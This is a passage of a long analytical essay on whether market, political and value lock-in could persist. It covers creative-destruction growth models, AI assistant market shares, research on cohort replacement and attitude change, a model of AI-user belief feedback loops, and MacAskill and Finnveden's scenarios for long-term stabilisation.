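Current market shares of AI assistants can't substitute for these measurements, because a firm may lead simply because it has more money or better researchers.

Several things could weaken the loop. Competitors can train their own models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation, and so gain from data they never collected. Zhang and Zhang mention this, but their equation for data leaves it out. Developers might also replace user data with material they commission from experts or generate with AI. Each additional conversation may improve a model less than the one before. Zhang and Zhang suggest requiring dominant firms to share feedback data. They argue that breaking up a firm without requiring this might fail because one of the parts could then become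 dominant.

Even a very strong loop would protect a leader only while user data remained important. Suppose that once every 50 years, on average, a new training method makes old data nearly useless, and that the leader has an even chance of losing its lead each time. Its chance of losing the lead from this alone would be about 1% a year, so it would almost certainly lose it within a thousand years.

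## Does innovation unseat incumbents, and does AI speed it up?

Creative destruction, a term the economist Joseph Schumpeter made famous in 1942, is the replacement of established firms and techniques by innovations. A training method that made a leading firm's data useless would be an example. If such replacements keep coming, no company can stay ahead for long just because its customers find it inconvenient to leave. AI could make these replacements more frequent, but customers may be no less dependent on the new leader than they were on the old one.

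### How long a monopoly lasts

In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model of economic growth based on creative destruction, for which they shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. The version below follows the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025).

One firm sells the best version of a product, holds a patent on it and earns a monopoly profit of π every year. Each year there is a chance z that an outsider invents a version γ times as good. The outsider then takes the whole market, and the old firm's patent is still valid but worthless. A monopoly therefore lasts 1/z years on average. If the interest rate is r, the monopolist's position is worth

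v = π·(1 + r)/(r + z)

Outsiders keep adding to their research until the last dollar spent brings in only a dollar of expected value. This gives

r + z = γ·ψ·m

where ψ is the productivity of research and m is the yearly profit per unit of quality.

If the interest rate is 5 percent and a monopoly has a 10 percent chance of being replaced each year, it lasts ten years on average and is worth seven years' profit. If AI triples that chance to 30 percent, the average falls to 3.3 years and the value to three years' profit. The firm's chance of still leading after 20 years falls from 12 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

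The smaller prize makes research less attractive, so research has to become more productive to compensate. In this example r + z rises from 0.15 to 0.35, which requires research to be about 2.3 times as productive as before. (In the full model the interest rate rises with economic growth, and the figure is closer to 2.6 if each innovation improves the product by 20 percent.)

Even with the faster rate, the market always has a monopolist. Over a thousand years, it would have about 300 in succession instead of 100.

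### Why leaders innovate less, and what they can do instead

A monopolist could try to stay ahead by making the next innovation itself, but it has less to gain than an outsider does. If the monopolist's current position is worth v, a 20 percent improvement would give an outsider a position worth 1.2v but would gain the monopolist only 0.2v. Research on which an outsider would break even would therefore return the monopolist about 17 cents per dollar spent. Economists call this the replacement effect, after a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow. The effect is weaker for larger innovations. If each one doubled the product's quality, the monopolist would get back 50 cents per dollar.

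Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but OpenAI launched the first popular chatbot. The replacement effect may be one reason. A chatbot that gives direct answers competes with Google's search advertising, and OpenAI had no such business to lose.

Established firms do innovate, and later versions of the model allow for this. Aghion's Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction* (2025), describes a version in which a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can overtake. Competition then pushes leading firms to innovate to pull ahead of their rivals, but it discourages innovation by those far behind.

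A monopolist can also protect itself by keeping newcomers out of the market. Aghion sees this as part of the theory's central contradiction, which is that the prospect of monopoly profit motivates people to innovate, but past winners can use that profit to block the next innovation. He thinks regulating a market economy is largely about managing this conflict. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that a patent can't protect a firm from a better product, so incumbents have a reason to lobby for rules that make entry or research harder.

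Faster innovation strengthens this motive. In the example above, a firm that could block all entry would be worth 21 years' profit. Blocking adds 14 years' profit to the firm's value when the chance of replacement is 10 percent a year, and 18 years' profit when the chance is 30 percent. AI could therefore shorten the tenure of leading firms while giving them more reason to turn soft lock-in into hard lock-in.

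### Turnover slowed before generative AI

In a typical year, more than a tenth of US firms enter or leave the market, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Industries in which more firms close also tend to have faster productivity growth, as the model predicts. But since the mid-2000s, US firms have been opening and closing less often, jobs have been moving between them at a lower rate, and productivity growth has slowed. Researchers have found a similar decline in other rich countries.

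Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates tried to explain the American decline with a model of competition between leaders and followers. They compared several possible causes, including changes in taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. The best explanation was that knowledge had begun to spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest. They also found that patents had become more concentrated among the firms that already held the most. Aghion cites this work to argue that when knowledge spreads more slowly, followers fall further behind and leaders become harder to displace.

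Aghion and several colleagues suggest another explanation, that information technology allowed the most efficient firms to expand into more lines of business. Growth rose at first, then slowed as these firms increasingly faced equally efficient rivals, which left less profit from innovating. Other economists point to slower growth in the workforce, since a country with fewer new workers needs fewer new firms. These causes could all have contributed.

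Turnover declined while the internet, smartphones and cloud computing were spreading and making it cheaper to start a business. A powerful general technology therefore doesn't guarantee more turnover, and AI might not increase it either.

### More new firms, most of them small

Several studies since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 have found that generative AI increases the number of new firms. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, divided China into 166,156 cells of about five square kilometers and counted more than 12 million company registrations between 2021 and 2024. They compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release. Each cell with an AI patent gained about five extra firms per quarter. Across the country, this comes to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6 percent of all new firms.

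All of the increase came from firms with registered capital below 1 million yuan, while fewer large firms started up. When Cai and colleagues used other kinds of patents in place of AI patents, the effect largely vanished, so general inventiveness probably doesn't explain it. The national total is less certain than the local comparison because some founders may have chosen a cell with AI expertise over one nearby, and any effect common to all cells would not show up in the comparison.

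*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) measured each US industry's exposure to AI by how much it relies on tasks that people were already giving to Claude. After ChatGPT's release, industries with high exposure had 20 percent more start-ups than those with low exposure. New firms in exposed industries had about 25 percent fewer employees each, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in new firms by 7 percent. These firms also appeared more often in places with little venture capital.

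Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, tracks applications to register US businesses through March 2026. His index of AI exposure runs from about −2 for agriculture to 2 for finance, and each additional point is associated with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications since October 2022. The link was weak at first and has persisted only since spring 2024, which fits the idea that better AI gradually made it easier to start a business. But applications in finance, the most exposed sector, grew by only 7 percent, the same as in construction. When Gallacher used 83 narrower sectors, the link appeared only when he gave larger sectors more weight. He can't rule out that something else about these sectors caused the growth.

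AI has probably increased business entry, since studies in two countries both point to an increase, though the two American studies are not fully independent because they use the same government data on business applications. Most of these new firms probably don't threaten incumbents. Gallacher finds that applications from people who planned to pay wages fell overall even as total applications surged. A dominant software company may lose no business to a hundred thousand one-person consultancies, even though a single well-chosen rival could ruin it. Many of the new firms also build their products on a model rented from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and so become those companies' customers.

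The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) reports that industries where a few firms do most of the AI innovation also tend to have more concentrated sales. Markups, the gap between price and cost, have grown faster at firms with more AI patents, especially in information technology. These are correlations, and firms that were already gaining market power may have patented more. The evidence on generative AI is mixed, showing both openings for smaller firms and advantages for firms that already had strong capabilities. Ordinary use of older kinds of AI had no significant link to market power.

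*Competition in the age of AI* also finds that large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups. Such purchases let innovation continue without unseating the incumbent. In the Aghion–Howitt model, if the monopolist bought every successful challenger for the full value of its invention, outsiders would do just as much research and products would improve at the same rate, but the monopolist would never lose its position. Incumbents can often outbid other buyers because the purchase also removes a competitor to their own product.

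### Market shares of AI assistants

The market for AI assistants is a useful test because it is young and changes quickly. Sensor Tower (2026), which estimates app and website use, reports that ChatGPT's share of users worldwide fell below half for the first time in March 2026. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's figures for the end of May: 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude.

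ChatGPT did not shrink, and in May it had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, compared with 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Many people are included in more than one of these counts. Fortune (2026) cites data showing that one in five AI users now uses several apps. If a ChatGPT user also tries Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls even though it hasn't lost a user.

Other measures give quite different shares. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports estimates of website visits. The marketing firm Graphite combines website visits with mobile app sessions. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives Graphite's result for September, and an earlier edition, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, covers late 2025.

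| What is counted | ChatGPT's earlier share | ChatGPT's later share |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users (Sensor Tower, Tech Newsday) | above 50% until March 2026 | 46.4% in May 2026 |
| Website visits (The Decoder) | 77.6% | 53.7% a year later |
| Website and app sessions (Graphite, EconoTimes) | 89.4% in late 2025 | over 81% in September 2026 |

The two session figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes DeepSeek and the earlier one doesn't. Graphite also sells marketing services related to AI and acknowledges a financial interest in showing that AI use is large. But it rightly points out that website visits leave out the 83 percent of use that takes place in apps. In counts of monthly users, someone who opens an assistant once a month counts as much as someone who uses it all day. ChatGPT's share has fallen on all three measures. Sessions are probably a better measure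 of how much people depend on it, and no rival has reached 10 percent of sessions.

ChatGPT has led the market from the start, but its rivals' positions change fast. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) tracks daily users of mobile apps in the United States, where Claude's share rose from 1.3 percent in December 2025 to 16.6 percent in July 2026, then slipped to 14.4 percent in August. Meta AI passed Gemini for second place, with 17.7 percent against 17.2 percent. Microsoft's Copilot lost 84 percent of its daily users between March and July.

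Some of this movement had little to do with innovation. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that Americans deleted ChatGPT in unusual numbers in March, after OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon, and that many appeared to switch to Claude, whose maker had declined one. In the worst week, deletions were about 200 percent above their usual level. This was the kind of shared shock that can end a convention in a large population, and it shows that many users could leave within days when they had a reason to.

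Claude may be getting harder to leave. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that the share of new Claude users still using it after six months rose from 25 to 45 percent. More users may have stayed because the product improved, or because they didn't want to lose the histories and habits they had built up. Retention figures alone can't distinguish these explanations, and even at the higher rate, more than half of new users leave within six months.

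The leading group is more stable than the shares within it. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026, according to Sensor Tower, so Claude ranks third by users but not by time. DeepSeek and Claude come from companies less than six years old, so newcomers can still get into the group. But Gemini and Meta AI belong to companies that have dominated other markets for well over a decade. Huang attributes Gemini's rise partly to its inclusion in Android phones and other Google services. When Gemini takes share from ChatGPT, the leading assistant loses ground to an older incumbent. Control of distribution isn't enough by itself, since Copilot collapsed even though Microsoft could promote it to hundreds of millions of Windows users.

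The suppliers that the assistants depend on change much less. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train large models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control well over half of the world's cloud computing, and Apple and Google control the operating systems on almost all smartphones. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. If Claude replaced ChatGPT, most of these companies would keep their positions.

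Meanwhile, the use of assistants keeps spreading. The OECD.AI article *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates that the share of people in 37 countries who use the three main chatbot websites rose from 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent a year later. Competition between suppliers probably contributes to this growth by making assistants better and cheaper.

### When the leader has the best research tools

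Faster innovation shortens a leader's tenure only if other firms make enough of the innovations. The table extends the earlier example by letting the leader make some of them itself.

| Yearly chance of an innovation | Share made by the leader | Yearly chance of replacement | Average tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 10% | 10 years |
| 30% | none | 30% | 3.3 years |
| 30% | two thirds | 10% | 10 years |
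| 30% | nine tenths | 3% | 33 years |

In the last row, innovation is three times as fast as in the first, yet the leader lasts more than three times as long.

The replacement effect normally discourages a leader from doing this much research. If each innovation improved the product's quality by 20 percent, research would pay for the leader only if each dollar it spent were more than six times as productive as an outsider's. If each innovation doubled the quality, the leader's spending would need to be only twice as productive. An AI developer might gain an advantage of this size by using its best model for its own research before selling access to anyone else. Nobody has measured how large the advantage is, and it would be brief if rivals soon had models nearly as good.

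The basic model also favors outsiders by assuming that they can start from the leader's latest product and improve on it. If the leader keeps its methods secret, a follower has to rediscover them first. Suppose the leader makes 60 percent of the innovations and a single follower makes the rest, and each innovation moves its maker one step forward. A follower one step behind has a two-thirds chance of ever catching up, and a follower five steps behind has a 13 percent chance. If AI makes both firms three times as fast, these chances stay the same, but the race is decided sooner. If the two firms were equally good at research, the follower would eventually catch up from any distance.

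Followers also catch up by copying. Employees change jobs, researchers publish papers, and competitors train models on the leader's outputs. Suppose the two firms make five innovations a year between them, in the same 60:40 split, and every two years the follower copies everything it lacks. The leader gets about two steps ahead before the follower catches up. If innovation becomes three times as fast and copying doesn't speed up, the leader gets six steps ahead. Faster innovation would then widen the gap, as would the slower spread of knowledge that Akcigit and Ates blame for the earlier decline in turnover. But AI might also speed up copying, for example by helping rivals work out how a product was made, in which case the gap need not widen.

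So far, rivals seem to have copied the leader fast enough for several companies to offer assistants of similar quality, which is decent evidence that the leader's research advantage has not been decisive. But most of those companies had billions of dollars to spend on computing, so faster innovation probably helps rich rivals in the leading group much more than outsiders. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Nobel laureates discuss creative destruction and the future of growth at SSE* reports Aghion's warning that AI would discourage entry and hold back growth if a few large firms monopolized it.

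A firm would need an extreme research advantage to stay in the lead for a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it could face only about a 0.07 percent chance of being replaced each year. If innovations arrived at a rate of 30 percent a year, the leader would have to make about 99.8 percent of them for as long as innovation continued. It's hard to see how a firm could do that without buying its rivals or blocking them.

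## Does generational turnover still change values?

A society's values can change because people change their minds, or because people with old values die and people with different ones take their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born at about the same time. If values change mainly through cohort replacement, they could last much longer in a society where people lived longer or the young agreed with the old.

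### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because it convinces them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They defined 3,076 narrow subfields around these scientists' recent work, using software that compares papers by their titles, abstracts and keywords. They compared these subfields with 31,142 others around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

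After a star scientist's death, the star's former coauthors published about 21 percent less in the subfield than the comparison would predict. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more, and within five years their gain offset the coauthors' decline. The increase was largest among influential papers. The number of papers by non-coauthors in the top 1 percent by citations rose about 38 percent.

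Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, though they weren't necessarily beginners. They brought newer ideas to the subfield's usual questions without radically disrupting it. This supports only part of Planck's principle, because although a death made room for outsiders, they were not a new generation, and the study measured publications rather than beliefs. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices.

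The stars rarely kept outsiders away directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder, and only three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away by choice because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure, which makes this a case of soft lock-in. Outsiders' output rose by 13 percent after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by less than 4 percent after the death of a less-cited one.

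The star's coauthors may sometimes also have acted as gatekeepers. Among the most-cited stars, outsiders' output rose by about 14 percent in subfields where relatively few coauthors had sat on grant panels, and didn't rise where more had. This is at best suggestive evidence, because it is a correlation and only about a tenth of the subfields were in the second group.

### How often do adults change their minds?

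Suppose a survey finds that 70-year-olds are less tolerant than 30-year-olds. The older group may have become less tolerant with age, or they may have grown up in a less tolerant time. Recent events can also affect people of all ages. In *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) points out that researchers must estimate these three effects from only two variables, because age is the survey year minus the year of birth.

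Interviewing the same people repeatedly gives a more direct answer. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analyzed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. If people change their minds for good, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does. If they waver around a settled view, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. The model is

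E(y₃) = α + φβ·y₂ + (1 − φ)β·y₁

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one, and φ is the weight on the more recent of them. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled views, and a φ close to 1 indicates lasting change.

For 75 of the 183 questions, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change, and φ was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they had all been wavering, about 129 would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, all the evidence of lasting change came from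 people aged 30 or younger.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different method to the same questions. Of 536 tests, 71 percent favored settled views, 16 percent favored lasting change, and the rest were inconclusive. Vaisey and Omar Lizardo (2016) found similar evidence in surveys of different people each year, concluding that cultural change comes mostly from cohort replacement. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion about literature in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*.

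Four years is a short time, though. If a different 1 percent of people changed their minds for good every two years, a quarter would have done so after 50 years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running panels, cites growing evidence that attitudes change after major life transitions. Still, according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, researchers are converging on the view that lasting change in adulthood is slow for most attitudes.

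### The speed limit on cohort replacement

If people live for about 60 years after reaching adulthood, new adults replace about a sixtieth of the adult population each year. Even if everyone who died had opposed something and every new adult supported it, support would rise by only 1.7 percentage points a year.

American support for same-sex marriage rose from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016, or 1.7 points a year, according to Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* (2017). Cohort replacement alone could have caused this only if the old and the young had disagreed completely. But polling figures in The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* show a gap of 34 points in 2003, when 17 percent of people born between 1928 and 1945 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 51 percent of people born after 1980. Replacing the older group with the younger would raise support by about 0.6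 points a year, roughly a third of the actual rate. By 2013, support had risen to 31 percent in the older group and 70 percent in the younger, which means many adults must have changed their minds.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, say that earlier studies also found change within cohorts to be much more important than replacement for these attitudes. But Hout (2020), in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, attributes the growing acceptance of sexual minorities mainly to cohort replacement. This disagreement probably comes from the method. Hout compares how well year of birth and year of interview predict people's answers, and finds larger differences between cohorts than between interview years for 69 percent of 276 measures. Year of birth predicts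 answers well if people born in 1910 and 1990 hold very different views. But only some cohorts die out within 30 years, so large differences between cohorts need not account for most of the change in that time.

Rosenfeld finds that opinion began to shift in 1992 in every birth cohort. He suggests two causes, Bill Clinton's support for gay rights in that year's presidential campaign and the large number of gay people who came out to friends and relatives during the 1990s. In a 2013 poll, about a third of the people who had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone who was gay.

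Same-sex marriage is an extreme case, since Rosenfeld found no other American attitude that had changed as much or as quickly. Support for legal abortion for a woman too poor to afford more children, for example, fell only from 48.9 percent in 1972 to 43.9 percent in 2016. But support for legalizing marijuana also rose too fast for cohort replacement alone to explain. According to Hout, it went from 36 to 65 percent between 2006 and 2018, or 2.4 points a year.

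Kiley and Vaisey attributed the change in views on marijuana mainly to cohort replacement. Their method can miss adults changing their minds, because a shift that moves everyone's answers in the same direction changes the constant α but not φ. Adults therefore probably change their minds more than these studies suggest, at least when opinion is moving across the whole country.

### How well must a belief be copied?

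Turnover changes values only if each cohort differs from the one before. Hout finds that for the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, each new cohort of Americans was more likely than the last to reject traditional gender roles. Then the differences between cohorts stopped growing. Eventually, the people who replace older Americans will hold much the same views as those who die, and turnover will no longer change the average view.

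A thousand years is about 40 generations of 25 years. If the number of people who hold a belief falls by 1 percent each generation, 67 percent of the original number (0.99⁴⁰) will hold it after a thousand years. If the number falls by 10 percent each generation, only 1.5 percent will. For half to remain after a million years, each generation could lose no more than about one holder in 58,000.

This arithmetic assumes that nobody outside the group ever takes up the belief. If conformity leads young people to adopt whatever most others believe, it can make up for the losses. In a model that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed in the 1980s, conformity changes the share of people who hold a belief, p, to

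p + D·p·(1 − p)·(2p − 1)

where D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. If p is 80 percent and D is 0.2, conformity adds 1.9 points per generation, more than the 0.8 points that a belief copied at 99 percent would lose. A belief that everyone held at first would settle at about 95 percent and stay there indefinitely. But if some shock pushed it below about 56 percent, it would die out, because conformity is too weak near the halfway point and works against the belief below it. At 90 percent copying, the belief can survive only if D is at least 0.89.

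Prestige can help even an unpopular belief survive. Suppose 5 percent of young people copy an admired elite whose members all hold the belief, and the rest learn from their parents, with believing parents passing it on 90 percent of the time. The share of believers then settles at 34 percent instead of falling towards zero. It stays there only as long as the elite keeps the belief. If the elite's members change their minds, prestige speeds up the change, which may be part of what happened when a leading presidential candidate supported gay rights in 1992.

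### Teachers that don't age

An AI tutor or adviser could take the place of the elite in this example. Human teachers retire and their successors bring different views, whereas a company could use the same AI system, or give its successors the same instructions, for many generations of students. But the company could also change overnight what the system teaches everyone. Cohorts taught by AI could therefore have very stable or very changeable values, depending on what its developers do.

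AI could also help medicine lengthen lives. If adult life lasted 120 years instead of 60, the maximum speed of cohort replacement would fall to about 0.8 percentage points a year. If generations also became twice as long, a belief that keeps 90 percent of its following from each generation to the next would keep 12 percent after a thousand years instead of 1.5 percent.

Longer careers for powerful people might matter less than one would expect. Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the effect of a star scientist's death came from stars who died relatively young, and that the deaths of older stars changed little. A few more years at the end of a career may therefore keep few newcomers out, though another 30 years at the height of someone's influence could keep out many more.

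AI models turn over much faster than people. If developers trained a new version every six months, there would be 2,000 versions in a thousand years. If each version passed on 99 percent of the content it inherited, about two billionths of the original would remain at the end. Keeping 67 percent would require each version to pass on 99.98 percent. But developers can store text and reuse it exactly, so old content could last as long as they kept training on it. It could also return through users, if people pick up ideas from one version and repeat them in conversations that developers use to train the next.

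### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop between models and users reinforces what people already believe, reduces the diversity of their views and may eventually lock false beliefs in place.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, which the AI forms by combining everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it partly repeats what they told it, so they count the same evidence more than once. The group locks in a false belief if

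(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.2, the left side is 4. Confidence roughly quadruples each time beliefs pass through the AI and back, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so later measurements can't correct the errors in the early ones. If both kinds of trust are 0.1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer.

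In this model, a belief is "false" if it isn't exactly right, so the group might be only slightly wrong. With many users, the condition for lock-in is easy to meet, but only because the AI counts each person's belief as separate evidence. If it averaged them instead, so that λ₁ was 1/(N − 1), people would have to trust the AI more than themselves for lock-in to occur. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gains independently of its users could counteract the loop.

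They also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinion on a controversial topic and announced a summary, and each person then updated their view. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, a divided group became nearly unanimous within 200 rounds. The loop can therefore produce agreement without new evidence, but the simulated people had no outside evidence that might have corrected them. They were also copies of a single model, so they may have agreed more readily than real people would.

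Qiu and colleagues' evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of the ideas in users' messages, mainly those about morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, although other measures gave mixed results for one of those dates. Among the most active 1 percent of users, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

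This only weakly supports the hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. People may raise a narrower range of ideas with a chatbot without changing what they believe, and one year is too short to show whether the narrowing lasts.

If the loop is real, it could weaken the effect of cohort replacement on values, even with death rates unchanged. Each model would learn from people who grew up with earlier models, so successive cohorts might differ less and less. But AI could also introduce young people to views that nobody around them holds, which might make old values harder to sustain. In Germany, medieval antisemitism persisted less in towns with more outside contact.

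## Could the sources of change run out?

The evidence on how long companies, states and beliefs last comes from a world in which people die, inventions keep arriving and outsiders compete. MacAskill argues in a Forethought essay that this record is a poor guide to the distant future because these causes of change may end. Society could then settle into one state, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot.

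Until now, people have had little control over the distant future because they die, can't determine what the next generation will value, and can't build institutions that reliably pursue their goals after they're gone. Inventions, natural disasters, rebellions, foreign rivals and their own mistakes have also upset their plans. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence could remove most of these obstacles within years or decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

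Four of the changes he discusses could make a society more stable even when nobody is trying to control it.

### Technological maturity

Technological maturity is a hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues count a technology as major only if its invention could cause a large shift in power. They note that new technologies have often changed people's values. Agriculture, for example, brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. With no major technologies left to invent, such changes would stop without anyone having to enforce it, and so would the innovations that now unseat leading firms.

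We don't know whether such a point exists or how far away it is, but progress might slow long before then as discoveries become harder to make. Values can also change without new technology. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi imagines someone in 600 CE wondering whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam, which owed little to any invention.

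Technological maturity would protect some conventions more than others. People could still abandon a bad convention for a much better one they already knew about. But if a convention was nearly as good as every known alternative, no invention could produce the large improvement that spreads quickly through any network.

### Immortality

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself, who would act as enforcers. In a free society, if nobody died of old age and few children were born, cohort replacement would nearly stop, and opinion would shift only when people changed their minds.

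It's unclear how much ending aging would affect how long governments last. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2005, called succession the key to a totalitarian state's longevity and warned against any technology that helps solve the succession problem. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. Both could be right, since most dictators may lose power in other ways before they grow old.

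Immortal people would also have a very long time to change their minds. If each person had a 1 percent chance every two years of a lasting change of mind on some question, fewer than 1 percent would hold the same view for a full thousand years. The average opinion could still stay the same if equal numbers moved in each direction, but immortality doesn't guarantee this.

People might close this gap by altering their own minds. MacAskill suggests that future technology could let a believer choose unshakeable certainty in a religion, or a party member choose permanent loyalty. Someone could even choose both to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey, which would make the preference self-sustaining. This would be soft lock-in if people did it freely, but if a community expelled anyone who refused, it would be more like the rules on caste, where members stop one another from leaving.

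### Designed successors

Values can also outlast the people who hold them if those people choose the values of their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose designers pick their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to pick their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule without surveillance, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime. People would be free to leave, but this is better classed as hard lock-in because the dictator would have blocked the alternatives by making sure that nobody wanted them.

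Designed successors could also entrench values in a society without a dictator. If most parents gave their children the moral views of the day, each generation would agree with the last, even though no authority required it. But the share of people holding each view could still change. Suppose 1 percent of a population holds a minority view, both groups pass on their views perfectly, and the minority's numbers grow 1 percent faster per generation. The minority would become the majority after about 460 generations, or 11,500 years at 25 years each. Perfect copying therefore keeps a society's values fixed only if no set of values helps its holders multiply faster than others.

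### A lasting defensive advantage

When defending territory is much easier than attacking it, groups can ignore their rivals. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers gradually displaced hunter-gatherers from good farmland on the major continents, but the islanders faced no such competition until ships could reach them.

Past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone found a way around them. MacAskill thinks space settlement could produce a permanent one, if star systems prove very hard to conquer. Whoever settled or bought them first could then keep them indefinitely. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so the initial division might happen quickly.

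Each owner would keep its territory because it could defend it, so the division of territory would be hard lock-in. A defensive advantage also removes outside pressure to change the customs inside each territory, but those customs might not be hard lock-in, because the inhabitants could still choose to abandon them.

### Stability by default

The best case for permanent soft lock-in combines several of these changes. Finnveden and colleagues list four conditions under which the world's values might stabilize "by default", without much dedicated effort:

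- Technological maturity prevents new technologies from upsetting the existing order.
- Human immortality reduces the drift that comes from one generation replacing another.
- People can cheaply and reliably give AI systems any goal, and the systems keep it.
- AI systems are equally good at gaining wealth and power whatever their final goals are, so no set of values tends to outcompete the rest.

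They call this combination "not very unlikely". The third condition matters because it would let people hand work to AI systems without their own values drifting towards those of the workers, as can happen when they employ humans. The fourth deals with the growing minority in the example above. If all four conditions held, many different values could coexist indefinitely without anyone suppressing any of them.

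Finnveden and colleagues offer this as a possibility but don't defend it in detail. Elsewhere they list the reasons people's goals change, including social pressure, new information and new arguments. None of the four conditions removes these. People might eventually hear every argument that could move them, but fashions and friendships would still influence them. Developers also can't yet give AI systems goals as reliably as the third condition requires.

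There is a more general reason to expect some features of society to stabilize eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly end up in one. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is 63 percent after 1,000 years and over 99 percent after 5,000. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* compares this to a golf ball that rolls around until it drops into a hole. He adds that the ball might never find a hole, or that something might knock it out again. He also expects values to drift so much beforehand that the ones that finally settle could seem almost completely alien to people today.

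### Lock-in escape velocity

A society can also become stable in stages, as in MacAskill's example of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a ruling group secures power for 10 years, then 20, then 40, doubling each time. Ten such terms would total about 10,000 years, and seventeen about 1.3 million.

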